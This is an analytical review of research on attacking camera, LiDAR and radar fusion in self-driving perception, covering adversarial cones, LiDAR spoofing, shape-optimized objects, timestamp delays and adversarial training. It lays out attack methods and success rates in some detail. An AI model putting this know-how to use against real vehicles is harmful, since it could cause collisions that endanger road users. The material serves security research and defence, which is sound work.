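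Cui and colleagues also optimized the cone's shape and then showed the altered cone to one sensor at a time. With altered camera images and clean LiDAR data, DeepInteraction's score fell from 0.543 to 0.049 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.443 to 0.372. With altered LiDAR data and clean images, DeepInteraction scored 0.366 and BEVFusion-MIT 0.241. DeepInteraction relied mainly on the camera to recognize this cone, even though adding a camera raises its published mAP by only 0.007. The simulated cone returned at most 34 LiDAR points per sweep, which may be too few for DeepInteraction to identify it by shape. Evidently, a detector that depends mainly on LiDAR on average can still be attacked through the camera with a single object that it recognizes mainly from images.

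These experiments ran only on a computer and used a single cone design. The altered cone appeared only in images from the front camera, one of six. Cui and colleagues leave tests with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work.

Attackers may not need to optimize their disturbances. Zhou and colleagues applied eight fixed disturbances, including several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, to the camera images of five models that combine a camera with radar. They used no knowledge of the models' parameters. Even moderate disturbances severely degraded object detection and depth estimation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' strong dependence on dense camera features.

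## Attacks on LiDAR or radar, and dependence on one sensor

Fused networks rarely use their sensors equally. The detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked get most of their accuracy from LiDAR, while the camera-radar models in the study by Zhou and colleagues get most of theirs from the camera. A model that barely uses a sensor will look robust to attacks on that sensor, so the result of a single-sensor attack is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model depends on the sensor attacked.

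### What each sensor contributes

Researchers usually measure a sensor's contribution with an ablation, which compares a system's scores with and without one part. Cheng and colleagues collected published ablations of five detectors with feature-level fusion. The developers had trained separate versions of each detector on different sensors.

| Detector | mAP, camera only | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both | Gain from adding the camera | Gain from adding LiDAR |
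|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 0.452 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 | 0.331 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 | 0.292 |
| TransFusion | not given | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 | – |
| DeepInteraction | not given | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 | – |

With only a camera, BEVFusion-PKU reaches an mAP of 0.227, but adding the camera to LiDAR raises mAP by only 0.030, so the LiDAR version probably finds most of what the camera version finds. The camera's information is therefore largely redundant for this task, which could allow LiDAR to correct a disturbed camera. The road patch still more than halved this detector's score.

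LiDAR's advantage over cameras is specific to placing bounding boxes in 3D. Among Wang and colleagues' YOLO models, which predict 2D bounding boxes, the camera-only version scored higher than the LiDAR-only one.

The one-sensor models in the table are separate networks with their own training, so their scores show how well a model can do with each sensor's data but not how much the fused model uses each sensor. A fused network might reach much the same score whether it used the camera for half of its decisions or not at all. To measure how much it uses a sensor, researchers have to disturb or remove that sensor's stream inside the trained network.

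### Why training favours one stream

A network can neglect a useful input. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that networks with several inputs are greedy learners, meaning that they come to rely on the input they can learn from fastest and then stop learning to use the others.

The usual training loss for classifiers makes this plausible. The correction to the right answer's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives that answer. An untrained network with 25 possible answers gives the right one a probability of about 0.04, so this factor is about 0.96. Once the faster stream has raised the probability to 0.95, the factor is 0.05, and the slower stream receives about a nineteenth of the original training signal.

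Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on networks with two branches that exchange information at several layers, a form of feature-level fusion. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two. To measure dependence, they cut the exchange by replacing what one branch receives from the other with its average over the training data. For a branch that processes colour video and also receives depth information, the measure is

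$$u(\text{depth}\mid\text{colour})=\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

where *A* is the colour branch's accuracy with the exchange and *A′* its accuracy without it. If cutting the exchange lowered accuracy from 80 to 30 per cent, *u* would be about 0.63.

Wu and colleagues found that value in one network that recognized hand gestures. In the opposite direction, from colour to the depth branch, the value was 0.01. The colour branch got most of its accuracy from the depth data, and the depth branch hardly used colour.

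They also trained networks on two copies of the same stream. The imbalance then averaged about zero over many training runs, so neither copy had a systematic advantage. With different streams, the average imbalance was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the task.

In the linear model with two distance sensors, the most accurate weights are unique as long as the sensors' errors differ. If both sensors always give the same reading, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same estimate. Weights of 1 and 0 are then as accurate as 0.5 and 0.5, so the training data provide no basis for choosing the more balanced pair. A network trained on identical copies, as in the experiment, can therefore come to depend on only one sensor.

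A test with handwritten digits shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Each example paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. The colour was strongly correlated with the digit in the training data, but mostly wasn't in the test data. A network given only the grey image was 99 per cent accurate, while the network given both images was 45 per cent accurate. This resembles a single-sensor attack because one stream became misleading while the other stayed clean and contained everything the network needed. However, nobody had optimized the misleading stream against the network.

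Wu and colleagues then gave extra training steps to whichever branch was learning more slowly. This raised accuracy on the digits from 45 to 91 per cent. On the gestures, it reduced the average imbalance from about 0.4 to 0.3 and hardly changed the accuracy. In a separate test, a common technique that pushes a network's weights towards zero made the imbalance worse. None of the experiments included an attack, so it is unknown whether more balanced networks resist attacks better.

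They also did not include input-level fusion, which has no separate branches to cut apart. Godfrey and colleagues, working with satellite images, shuffled one stream among the test examples, a method that works for any design. Early fusion may not prevent the imbalance, since Wang and colleagues suspected that YOLO-Early made little use of its LiDAR data.

### What a camera measures well and badly

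Dependence on LiDAR gives an attacker a reason to target it, and the geometry of cameras makes this easier than it seems. A camera turns a point in space into a pixel. If the point lies *X* metres to the side, *Y* metres up and *Z* metres ahead, its position in the image is

$$(u,v)=\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\;\frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Doubling *X*, *Y* and *Z* leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, so every point on a straight line from the camera lands on the same pixel.

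In a camera image with a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 25 metres ahead is 43 pixels tall. Moving the car one metre sideways shifts it by 29 pixels, but moving it one metre further away only reduces its height to a little under 42 pixels. A van 3 metres tall at 50 metres would also be 43 pixels tall. A network can estimate the distance from the usual size of cars, but much less precisely than the direction.

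A box around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid in space, called a frustum, with its tip at the camera. Any LiDAR point inside the frustum matches the camera image in direction, whatever its distance.

### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, used this geometry to attack fused systems through LiDAR alone. In their scenario, the attacker sends false signals to the LiDAR but cannot tamper with the camera and knows nothing about the model. The researchers tested eight perception systems.

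| System | Sensors | Where the streams meet |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | LiDAR | no merge |
| Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet | camera and LiDAR | camera detections select the LiDAR points to examine |
| AVOD, EPNET | camera and LiDAR | feature level |
| Baidu Apollo | camera and LiDAR | decision level |

They began with naive spoofing, which places false points regardless of what the camera image shows. Fusion mostly defeated this attack, which generally succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts against AVOD and the two Frustum models. EPNET was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even on clean data. LiDAR-only detectors without a specialized defence often reported a false object when the points appeared close in front of the car. A fused detector can reject such an object because the camera image shows nothing in that direction.

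The researchers then placed the points in line with a real car, in front of it or behind it. They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven of the systems, using KITTI recordings. Against every system, the attack could use nearly all cars between 15 and 40 metres away to create a false object. With targets at 35 metres, it could also hide about half of the real cars from every system except EPNET. The four fused systems had no clear advantage over the LiDAR-only ones, even though their camera images were not attacked.

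Hallyburton and colleagues counted an attack on a car as successful if at least one of the tested combinations of number and distance of points worked, so these percentages are not success rates per attempt. If each of 100 combinations had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would work for 99.4 per cent of cars, but an attacker who picked one at random would usually fail. The gap between naive spoofing and the new attack is therefore smaller than it appears from the percentages. However, an attacker can try repeatedly, and the researchers argue that a few successes are enough to cause harm.

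In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added only 20 false points, scattered at random behind the car, and Frustum-PointNet placed the car at the false points instead of the real ones. This system allows only one 3D box for each camera detection. The rule keeps out false objects that the camera doesn't detect, but it also means that a false box replaces the real one. A driving system that overestimates the distance to a car may brake too late.

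The attack also worked on Apollo, despite its decision-level fusion. In a driving simulator, a sequence of false points misled the vehicle's tracking and control. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Apollo giving more weight to LiDAR results. If they are right, decision-level fusion kept the camera's detection intact but gave it too little weight.

None of the eight systems merges raw inputs. A network that did might resist this attack better, because a cluster of distant points inside a car's outline creates a jump in depth with no matching edge in colour. However, laser pulses also pass through car windows and return from whatever lies behind, so such jumps occur in clean data too. It is an open question whether a network could learn to tell these jumps from an attack.

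Adding a second camera for the stereo check that Pajic proposed would help at short range, but the check would be weakest at long range. If the cameras are half a metre apart and have the same focal length as before, a car 25 metres away appears in positions that differ by 14.4 pixels between the two images. At 32 metres, the difference is 11.3 pixels, so a false shift of seven metres would be noticeable. For a car at 80 metres, the same shift changes the difference by only 0.4 pixels.

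Defences that check only the LiDAR data can be made to reject real objects. One defence, CARLO, rejects a detected object if many laser beams seem to pass through it, since a solid car would block them. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false points behind a real car can make CARLO reject that car. In simulation, this removed cars 50 metres away in more than 40 per cent of attempts.

### Whether a real laser can do it

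Other researchers had attacked fused models by 2021, mostly with more access or more elaborate equipment. According to Cheng and colleagues, Won Park and colleagues focused on digital attacks against an early fusion model that used images from a single viewpoint, while Tu and colleagues disturbed camera and LiDAR data separately, using physical objects that would need an industrial 3D printer to make.

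Hallyburton and colleagues backed their simulations with a physical test on one sensor, the VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR. A laser device behind a target car created a stable cluster of false points and moved it along the line of sight, which showed that an attacker can control where the points appear. They ran their millions of attacks on detectors in simulation, with at most 200 false points, a number that earlier laboratory work had reached.

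The researchers describe five traffic situations in which the attack could arise. They considered three feasible with the technology of the time, and in all three the laser device was roughly in line with the target car. The other two needed more precise aiming than anyone had demonstrated. The researchers also had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the device and the target car moving, as they normally would be on a road.

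This evidence does not automatically apply to current sensors. The spoofing method exploits the regular pattern of a LiDAR's pulses. Varying this pattern unpredictably would make it much harder to place false points at a chosen distance, but an attacker with a better laser might produce more points than the simulations assumed. The simulations show how detectors respond to false points already in the data, but how easily an attacker can insert those points has to be measured for each type of LiDAR. In a 2024 conference paper, Cheng and colleagues still considered LiDAR attacks harder and more expensive than a printed patch, which was one of their reasons for targeting the camera.

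### Radar corruption in camera-radar models

Zhou and colleagues ran the corresponding tests for cameras and radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Two of their five models detect objects, and three estimate the distance to each point in the image. The tables below cover one of each kind. CRN is a detector that merges camera and radar features on an overhead map. Cam&mmWave estimates depth and merges the features through a gate, which controls how much of each sensor's features passes through.

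The first table covers three of the eight camera disturbances. Each cell gives the clean score, then the scores at the lowest and highest strengths tested. Lower is better for the depth error, which is presumably in metres.

| Camera disturbance | CRN, mAP | Cam&mmWave, mean depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.473 → 0.442 → 0.353 | 2.037 → 4.004 → 10.533 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.473 → 0.407 → 0.354 | 2.037 → 7.156 → 10.421 |
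| Distortion from an extra lens | 0.473 → 0.434 → 0.366 | 2.037 → 3.836 → 7.738 |

The second table covers the three kinds of radar corruption.

| Radar corruption | CRN, mAP | Cam&mmWave, mean depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in measured distance | 0.575 → 0.569 → 0.530 | 2.037 → 2.045 → 2.307 |
| Missing points | 0.575 → 0.572 → 0.559 | 2.037 → 2.045 → 2.091 |
| False points | 0.575 → 0.582 → 0.537 | 2.037 → 2.042 → 2.072 |

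CRN's clean score differs between the tables, so only changes within a table are meaningful. At the highest strengths shown, the camera disturbances lowered its mAP by 23 to 25 per cent and the radar corruptions lowered it by 3 to 8 per cent. Cam&mmWave has the same clean error in both tables. Disturbing the camera raised its error to between four and five times the clean value, while disturbing the radar raised it by at most 13 per cent.

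The damage to the detectors may be worse than 25 per cent suggests. Zhou and colleagues disturbed only the front camera, one of six in the nuScenes dataset. At the highest strength, all eight disturbances left CRN with an mAP between 0.353 and 0.373. RADIANT, the other detector, fell from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.285. Each detector's scores are so close together that they may have reached a floor, where the detector misses nearly everything in the front view but still works normally in the other five. If so, the clean radar data did little to help the detectors find objects in the front view.

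Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak effect of radar corruption to how the models use radar. The camera supplies dense information, while radar supplies only sparse points. A detector typically finds candidate objects in the image and keeps only the radar points that match a candidate. It also gives less weight to low-confidence points. A false radar point on an empty stretch of road therefore has little influence.

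This filter resembles the agreement that protected fused detectors from naive LiDAR spoofing, and it might have the same gap. A false radar point in line with a real car could match the camera's candidate and pass. The corruption of measured distances comes closest to testing this, because it gives real radar points a wrong distance and presumably keeps their direction. It harmed both models more than the other two corruptions did, but the effect was still small. CRN's average error in locating objects rose from 0.416 to 0.453, even though distance is what radar measures best. CRN seems to make limited use even of the radar points it keeps.

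The depth models use radar distances more directly, and the largest distance errors affected them more. Mean error rose by 13 per cent for Cam&mmWave, 17 per cent for DORN and 21 per cent for RC-PDA.

Adding a few false radar points raised CRN's mAP from 0.575 to 0.582 and RADIANT's from 0.380 to 0.386. False data should not improve a detector, so differences of this size in these tables are probably noise.

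The strengths of the two sensors' disturbances also cannot be compared, because no common scale relates losing 70 per cent of the radar points to a given amount of blur. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues did not optimize any of the disturbances against the models. In the camera-LiDAR detectors, random pixel values did limited damage, but optimized patches made objects disappear. An optimized radar attack could likewise do far more damage than random corruption did. The result also does not show how input-level fusion would perform, since none of the five models uses it.

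### Resisting an attack or ignoring the sensor

A model can withstand an attack on one sensor because another sensor corrects the false data, or because the model hardly uses the attacked sensor. Both cases may produce the same scores under attack. Suppose the linear model gave sensor A a weight of 0.95 and sensor B a weight of 0.05. A disturbance of 1 metre in B would move the estimate by only 5 centimetres, so the model would look very robust. But the same disturbance in A would move it by 95 centimetres, and B could do almost nothing to correct it.

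Removing or shuffling the sensor's data helps to distinguish the two cases. If the score hardly changes, the model's resistance to attacks on that sensor is no evidence that fusion protects it. CRN lost only 3 per cent of its mAP when 70 per cent of the radar points were missing. The remaining points may have been enough, but given the other results, it is more probable that radar contributes little. A test with no radar data would show which explanation is correct.

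The fused systems that resisted naive LiDAR spoofing must have been using the LiDAR, because false points in line with a real car misled them. The camera protected them only against false objects in directions where it detected nothing.

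## When sensors are misled together or fall out of step

If an attack affects only the camera or only the LiDAR, the other sensor still records the scene correctly and without delay. An attacker can remove that safeguard with one object that misleads several sensors, or with separate false signals that match each other. A clean sensor can also become less useful when another sensor's data lags behind it, even though every measurement is genuine.

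### One object that hides from both sensors

A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects its LiDAR points, and false laser signals add points to the LiDAR data without adding a matching object to the image. In 2021, Cao and colleagues looked for a change that would affect both sensors and chose shape, because dents and bumps on a surface move the LiDAR points and also change the pixels in the image. They reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car without changing their colours.

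In simplified form, they searched for the shape *S* that solves

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[c_{\text{camera}}(t(S))+c_{\text{LiDAR}}(t(S))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|S-S_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here *S*₀ is the normal object, and the two *c*'s are the camera and LiDAR networks' confidences in detecting the reshaped one. The average is taken over different positions and angles *t* so that the object stays hidden as the car approaches. The limit *ε* keeps the reshaped object looking like a slightly worn version of the original. The optimization mattered, because random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes.

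Cao and colleagues attacked the perception systems of Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both use decision-level fusion with fixed rules. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, since no rule can then recover it. In the earlier example of units that combine a camera signal *c* and a LiDAR signal *l*, such an attack reduces both signals to 0, so the unit that needs both sensors and the unit that needs only one each output 0.

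The researchers had full access to the networks and digitally inserted each object into 100 KITTI scenes where the networks detected the normal version. Across the pairings of camera and LiDAR networks they tested, the cone and the bench escaped detection in every scene, and the toy car in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes. Toy cars made to evade one pairing also evaded the others about 75 per cent of the time.

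The physical evidence is more limited. In one test without a camera, the researchers drove a LiDAR-equipped car around a 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. An older Apollo LiDAR network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. To test both sensors, they placed a small printed cone on a model road at roughly one-seventh scale. The networks detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both missed the reshaped cone at 18 of the 20.

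With so few positions tested, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70 per cent. The positions also correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres from a full-sized car, too close for it to stop for an object at normal speeds. Digital tests covered 5 to 35 metres, and the cone went undetected in over 95 per cent of cases on average.

In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs at 30 kilometres an hour and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. Every run used the same straight lane, so the result shows that the attack is repeatable but not that it would work on many different roads.

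These results matter for Mobileye's argument that the reliabilities of two separate subsystems can be multiplied. If each subsystem misses an ordinary cone once in 100 encounters and the misses are independent, both miss it once in 10,000. But a cone shaped to evade both subsystems makes them miss it together, so the second subsystem adds almost no protection.

### Learned fusion and a third sensor

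Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at other positions, but warned that an object's shape might affect radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, then attacked camera, LiDAR and radar together with a single type of object. On a real-world vehicle testbed, two small objects continuously hid a target vehicle from the perception system, whereas the reshaped cone had hidden only itself. The paper's abstract describes fusion as combining results from the three sensors, which suggests decision-level fusion.

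The 2021 study did not test fusion by neural networks. Cui and colleagues, who recoloured a traffic cone to attack detectors through the camera, also adapted the 2021 method to two detectors with feature-level fusion. DeepInteraction missed the reshaped cone at 73 per cent of positions, but BEVFusion-MIT missed it at only 3 per cent. The low figure is weak evidence that BEVFusion-MIT resists such objects, because the adapted method had to find one shape for all scenes, while the original fitted a shape to each scene. Cui and colleagues' own method of reshaping the cone hid it from BEVFusion-MIT at 60 per cent of the same positions.

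Their full attack, AdvMTO, changes both colour and shape. The table gives results for the altered cone reaching one sensor at a time and reaching both together. For each case, it gives the drop in detection score and the share of positions where the score fell below the 0.3 cut-off.

| Sensors that received the altered cone | DeepInteraction, fall in score | Cone lost | BEVFusion-MIT, fall in score | Cone lost |
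|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera | 0.494 | 100% | 0.072 | 24% |
| LiDAR | 0.177 | 28% | 0.202 | 64% |
| both | 0.526 | 100% | 0.263 | 82% |

For BEVFusion-MIT, the drops in score from altering each sensor's data separately add up to 0.274, almost the same as the drop when both sensors received the altered cone. The clean stream therefore seems to contribute its own share of the score without cancelling the effect of the altered one, much as in a weighted sum. Altering the camera data alone made DeepInteraction miss the cone everywhere, so altering the LiDAR data as well could not raise its failure rate.

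Many detectors also use earlier frames, which could in principle correct a misleading current one, but an altered object that stays on the road appears in those frames too and removes this benefit. Cui and colleagues tested this on BEVFormer, the camera-only detector, by keeping the altered cone in the current image and changing only the earlier frames. Even when the earlier frames showed a normal cone, the detector still missed the cone at 71 per cent of positions, compared with 86 per cent when they showed the altered one.

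These results depend on how the earlier LiDAR sweeps are simulated. The measured success rate against BEVFusion-MIT was 59 per cent when the researchers copied the cone's current LiDAR points into those sweeps, and 82 per cent when they simulated each sweep from the car's position at that time.

### False data that match

Fused detectors mostly rejected naive LiDAR spoofing because the camera image showed no object in the same place. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose attacking both sensors together. An infrared projector would create a false pedestrian or car in the camera image while a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR data.

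A network that is sensitive to agreement offers no protection here, because both streams contain the false object. If the false data in both streams were identical to data from a real pedestrian, no fusion method, early or late, could distinguish the two without other information, such as data from a third sensor or the object's movement over time.

Matching the two signals would be difficult on a road. At 30 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves a false object sideways by half a metre, about the width of a pedestrian. Both signals must also reach the moving target car within the same fusion cycle, which is roughly a tenth of a second for the LiDAR used in KITTI.

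Khan and Hasan simulated the hardware's intended output without building or testing the hardware itself. They pasted a patch into the camera image and added a cluster of points to the LiDAR data, to fake a car in 200 KITTI scenes and a pedestrian in 200. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. The attacks succeeded for 176 cars and 166 pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall.

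This figure probably does not measure an attack on fusion. The paper describes a pipeline that extracts image features, attaches them to the LiDAR points and passes the result to a detector. It calls this early fusion, though it is closer to feature-level fusion. But the detector in the experiment is PointPillars, which is normally a LiDAR-only network and which Hallyburton and colleagues tested as one. The false points came from objects in other KITTI scenes, so PointPillars could well have detected them without the image.

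Khan and Hasan do not report a control with false points and an unaltered image, which would show whether the matching patch made any difference. If the false points alone succeeded nearly as often, the 85.5 per cent success rate would be due mostly to LiDAR spoofing.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Fusion also requires data captured at the same moment. Cameras in cars typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, so their data rarely coincide exactly. Each sensor attaches a timestamp to its data, and the system pairs a camera frame with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest, if the gap is within a set tolerance.

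Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe an attack called DejaVu that exploits this pairing. It leaves the sensor data unaltered and makes their timestamps wrong. If *t* is the time on the label and *u* the time when the sensor really recorded the data, the system checks only the first of these two gaps:

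$$\text{reported gap}=|t_{\text{camera}}-t_{\text{LiDAR}}|,\qquad \text{real gap}=|u_{\text{camera}}-u_{\text{LiDAR}}|$$

A LiDAR scan that is a tenth of a second old but carries a current timestamp has a reported gap of zero.

At ten frames a second, a one-frame delay makes an object moving at 20 metres a second appear 2 metres from its true position. The car's own motion has the same effect, so a parked vehicle also appears 2 metres off when the car is travelling at that speed.

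In the linear model with two distance sensors, suppose an oncoming car is 20 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres a second. Sensor B reads 20 metres, while sensor A, which has a weight of 0.8, is one frame late and reads 22. The fused estimate is 21.6 metres, so the vehicle may brake late. The readings differ by 2 metres, which is less than their normal variation of about 2.2 metres, so nothing looks wrong.

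Sideways motion causes a different error. A car crossing the road 25 metres ahead at the same speed moves 58 pixels in a tenth of a second in the image from a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels. A 4-metre car spans 115 pixels, so about half of its old LiDAR points fall on pixels that now show the background. A network that combines the two streams by position then attaches the wrong image features to those points.

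### What one frame of delay did

Shahriar and colleagues tested two detectors on recorded data. MVXNet, trained on KITTI, attaches camera features to LiDAR data near the input of its LiDAR network. This is a form of feature-level fusion because a separate image network extracts the camera features first, although the researchers call it early fusion. BEVFusion-MIT, tested on nuScenes, merges features on an overhead map. The table gives the mAP for cars when the named stream is delayed by one frame.

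| Detector | No delay | Camera delayed | LiDAR delayed | Both delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 0.841 | almost unchanged | 0.097 | about the same as LiDAR alone |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.888 | 0.82 | 0.305 | 0.096 |

The LiDAR delay cut MVXNet's score by 88.5 per cent for cars, 61 per cent for pedestrians and 55 per cent for cyclists. The percentages for the two detectors are not directly comparable, because a "frame" of delay may last much longer in nuScenes than in KITTI. The nuScenes LiDAR records 20 scans a second, but the labels come only twice a second.

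The loss may come from the old LiDAR scan itself rather than from a conflict between the streams. If a predicted box for a 4-metre car lies 2 metres behind the true one, the boxes share 2 metres of a combined length of 6, so their overlap is one third, too little for the detection to count as correct. A LiDAR-only detector that worked perfectly on the old scan would make the same error. The study includes no LiDAR-only detector, so it is unclear how much of the loss would have occurred without fusion.

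The results for BEVFusion-MIT suggest that old data can do more damage than conflicting data. When both streams were one frame late, they matched each other, but the score fell to its lowest value, 0.096. When only the LiDAR was late, the up-to-date camera kept the score at 0.305, so fusion provided some protection. MVXNet gained almost nothing from its up-to-date camera, which is consistent with a model that relies heavily on LiDAR for position.

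The pattern was different for MMF-JDT, a feature-level network that detects cars and tracks them from frame to frame. Its tracking accuracy, a score that penalizes missed cars, false detections and confused identities, fell by 73 per cent when the camera was three frames late. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 per cent when both streams were five frames late, but by 60.5 per cent when the streams had different random delays. For this network, the mismatch seems to matter more than the age of the data. The small loss under equal delays is surprising, since positions half a second old should also score badly, but the scoring may have allowed for the shared delay.

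An attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network to change the timing, which is much more demanding than placing an object on the road. Shahriar and colleagues built a small automotive Ethernet test network in which computers replayed KITTI recordings in place of live sensors. Interfering with the shared clock made the system pair data from clearly different moments.

The researchers also ran Autoware in a simulator and replaced current LiDAR data with old data that carried new timestamps. In one case the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These results are weak evidence about fusion, because object detection in that version of Autoware relied mainly on LiDAR. The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

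### When the calibration is wrong

Fusion also depends on calibration, the stored position and angle of each sensor relative to the others, which the system uses to match LiDAR points to camera pixels. If a knock turns the camera by one degree and the stored values stay the same, LiDAR points near the centre of the image land about 13 pixels from where they belong, for a focal length of 720 pixels.

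A pedestrian half a metre wide fills about 14 pixels at 25 metres, so the calibration error would place nearly all her LiDAR points beside her in the image. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide fills 52 pixels, so about three-quarters of its points would still land on it. As with a delay, every measurement is genuine. But a calibration error shifts the whole scene even when nothing moves, so a system could detect it by comparing the edges of buildings and poles in the two streams over time. A delay causes no shift, and no harm, while the car and its surroundings are stationary.

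### Which claims and designs these results affect

| Study | What the attacker disturbs | Where the streams merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | camera and LiDAR, through one object | decision level |
| Zhu, Miao and colleagues | camera, LiDAR and radar, through one type of object | probably decision level |
| Cui and colleagues | camera and LiDAR, through one object | feature level |
| Khan and Hasan | camera and LiDAR, through matching false signals | described as feature level, but perhaps LiDAR only |
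| Shahriar and colleagues | the timing of one or both streams | feature level |

Objects that mislead several sensors, and matching false signals sent to different sensors, violate the assumption that one sensor remains unaffected. This limits how much safety fusion provides by resisting single-sensor attacks, but it does not contradict the claim that fusion resists them.

A delay to the LiDAR alone can satisfy the single-sensor assumption, because the camera data remain correct and current. The attacker replaces the current data *xᵢ*(*t*) with older data *xᵢ*(*t* − *k*). Individual values may change a lot, so a limit on the delay *k* describes the attack better than the usual budget *ε*. MVXNet's collapse is therefore evidence against the claim that a fused system is safe as long as one sensor stays clean. Delaying both streams, or disturbing the clock they share, is not a single-sensor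 attack.

None of these studies tested input-level fusion. A reshaped cone would probably be a problem for it too, because the colours and depths both come from the same altered surface. Their edges still line up, so a network that compared them would find that they agree.

Delays might harm input-level fusion more than the other designs. If its first layer has learned to respond where colour and depth edges coincide, a delay that shifts the depth map sideways would weaken its response to real objects. Delaying the LiDAR input of YOLO-Early and YOLO-Late by one frame would test this. Both detectors draw their boxes on the current camera image, so the test would also show whether a current image can keep the boxes in the right place when the depth data are old.

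## Training against attacks and discarding the attacked sensor

When an attack reaches only one sensor, the other streams may still contain the right answer, but a network trained on clean data often fails to use it. Some researchers have tried to train the network to depend less on any one sensor. Others have added a component that looks for the disturbed stream and excludes it. This generally requires at least three sensors with overlapping information, because a disagreement between two doesn't reveal which is wrong.

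### Training for the worst single sensor

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, begin with a linear model of two sensors that share part of their information. The model has to predict

$$y=\beta_1 z_1+\beta_2 z_2+\beta_3 z_3$$

Only the first sensor measures *z*₁, only the second measures *z*₂, and both measure *z*₃. The first two quantities are complementary and the third is redundant. The fused model can take *z*₃ from either sensor or from both, with weights *g*₁ and *g*₂. It predicts clean data perfectly whenever *g*₁ + *g*₂ = *β*₃.

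The choice matters once there is noise in one sensor. If the noise in each measured quantity is independent and has variance *σ*², noise in sensor *i* alone causes an average squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\beta_i^2+g_i^2\right)$$

Suppose *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃ are 1, 2 and 3, and *σ*² is 1.

| Source of the shared information | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | Error, noise in sensor 1 | Error, noise in sensor 2 |
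|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensor 2 only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| mostly sensor 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Kim and Ghosh prove that training with noise in both sensors at once leads to the equal split. The weights in the last row give the smallest worst-case error. They take more of the shared information from sensor 1 because the model already depends on sensor 2 for the larger complementary part. No choice of weights can bring the errors below 1 and 4, because each sensor measures something the other doesn't.

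To train deep networks for the worst case, they use this loss:

$$\max_i\; L\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\epsilon_i,\dots,x_n),\,y\big)$$

At every second step, the algorithm corrupts each sensor in turn and updates the network using whichever corruption caused the largest loss. The other steps use clean data to preserve normal accuracy.

An appendix extends the analysis to optimized attacks on a simple linear classifier, where the effect of an attack on sensor *i* is proportional to |*β*ᵢ| + |*g*ᵢ|. Kim and Ghosh conclude that if neither sensor's complementary information is too dominant, ordinary adversarial training on both sensors at once can protect against single-sensor attacks equally well. However, their proof doesn't guarantee that joint training will produce this result. With the numbers above, a joint attack has a total effect of 6 for every row of the table, so joint training does not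 favor the last row, where an attack on either sensor has an effect of 3, over the first row, where an attack on sensor 2 has an effect of 5.

### What the training achieved against noise

Kim and Ghosh tested their method on AVOD, the feature-level detector that Wang and colleagues later attacked. They added strong random noise to either the image's colours or the LiDAR points' positions. The table shows average precision, out of 100, for detecting KITTI cars in 3D at moderate difficulty. The last column shows the difference between the noisy-camera and noisy-LiDAR scores.

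| Training data | Clean | Worse of the two sensors noisy | Difference between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| noise in each sensor alternately | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 |
| noise in whichever sensor causes the larger loss | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |

Training for the worst sensor raised the lowest score by 20 points and nearly equalized the two sensors' scores. The clean score in this table fell by 5.6 points, although according to the abstract the method preserves performance on clean data. For easy and hard cars, the clean score fell by less than half a point, so it is uncertain how much the training reduces clean performance.

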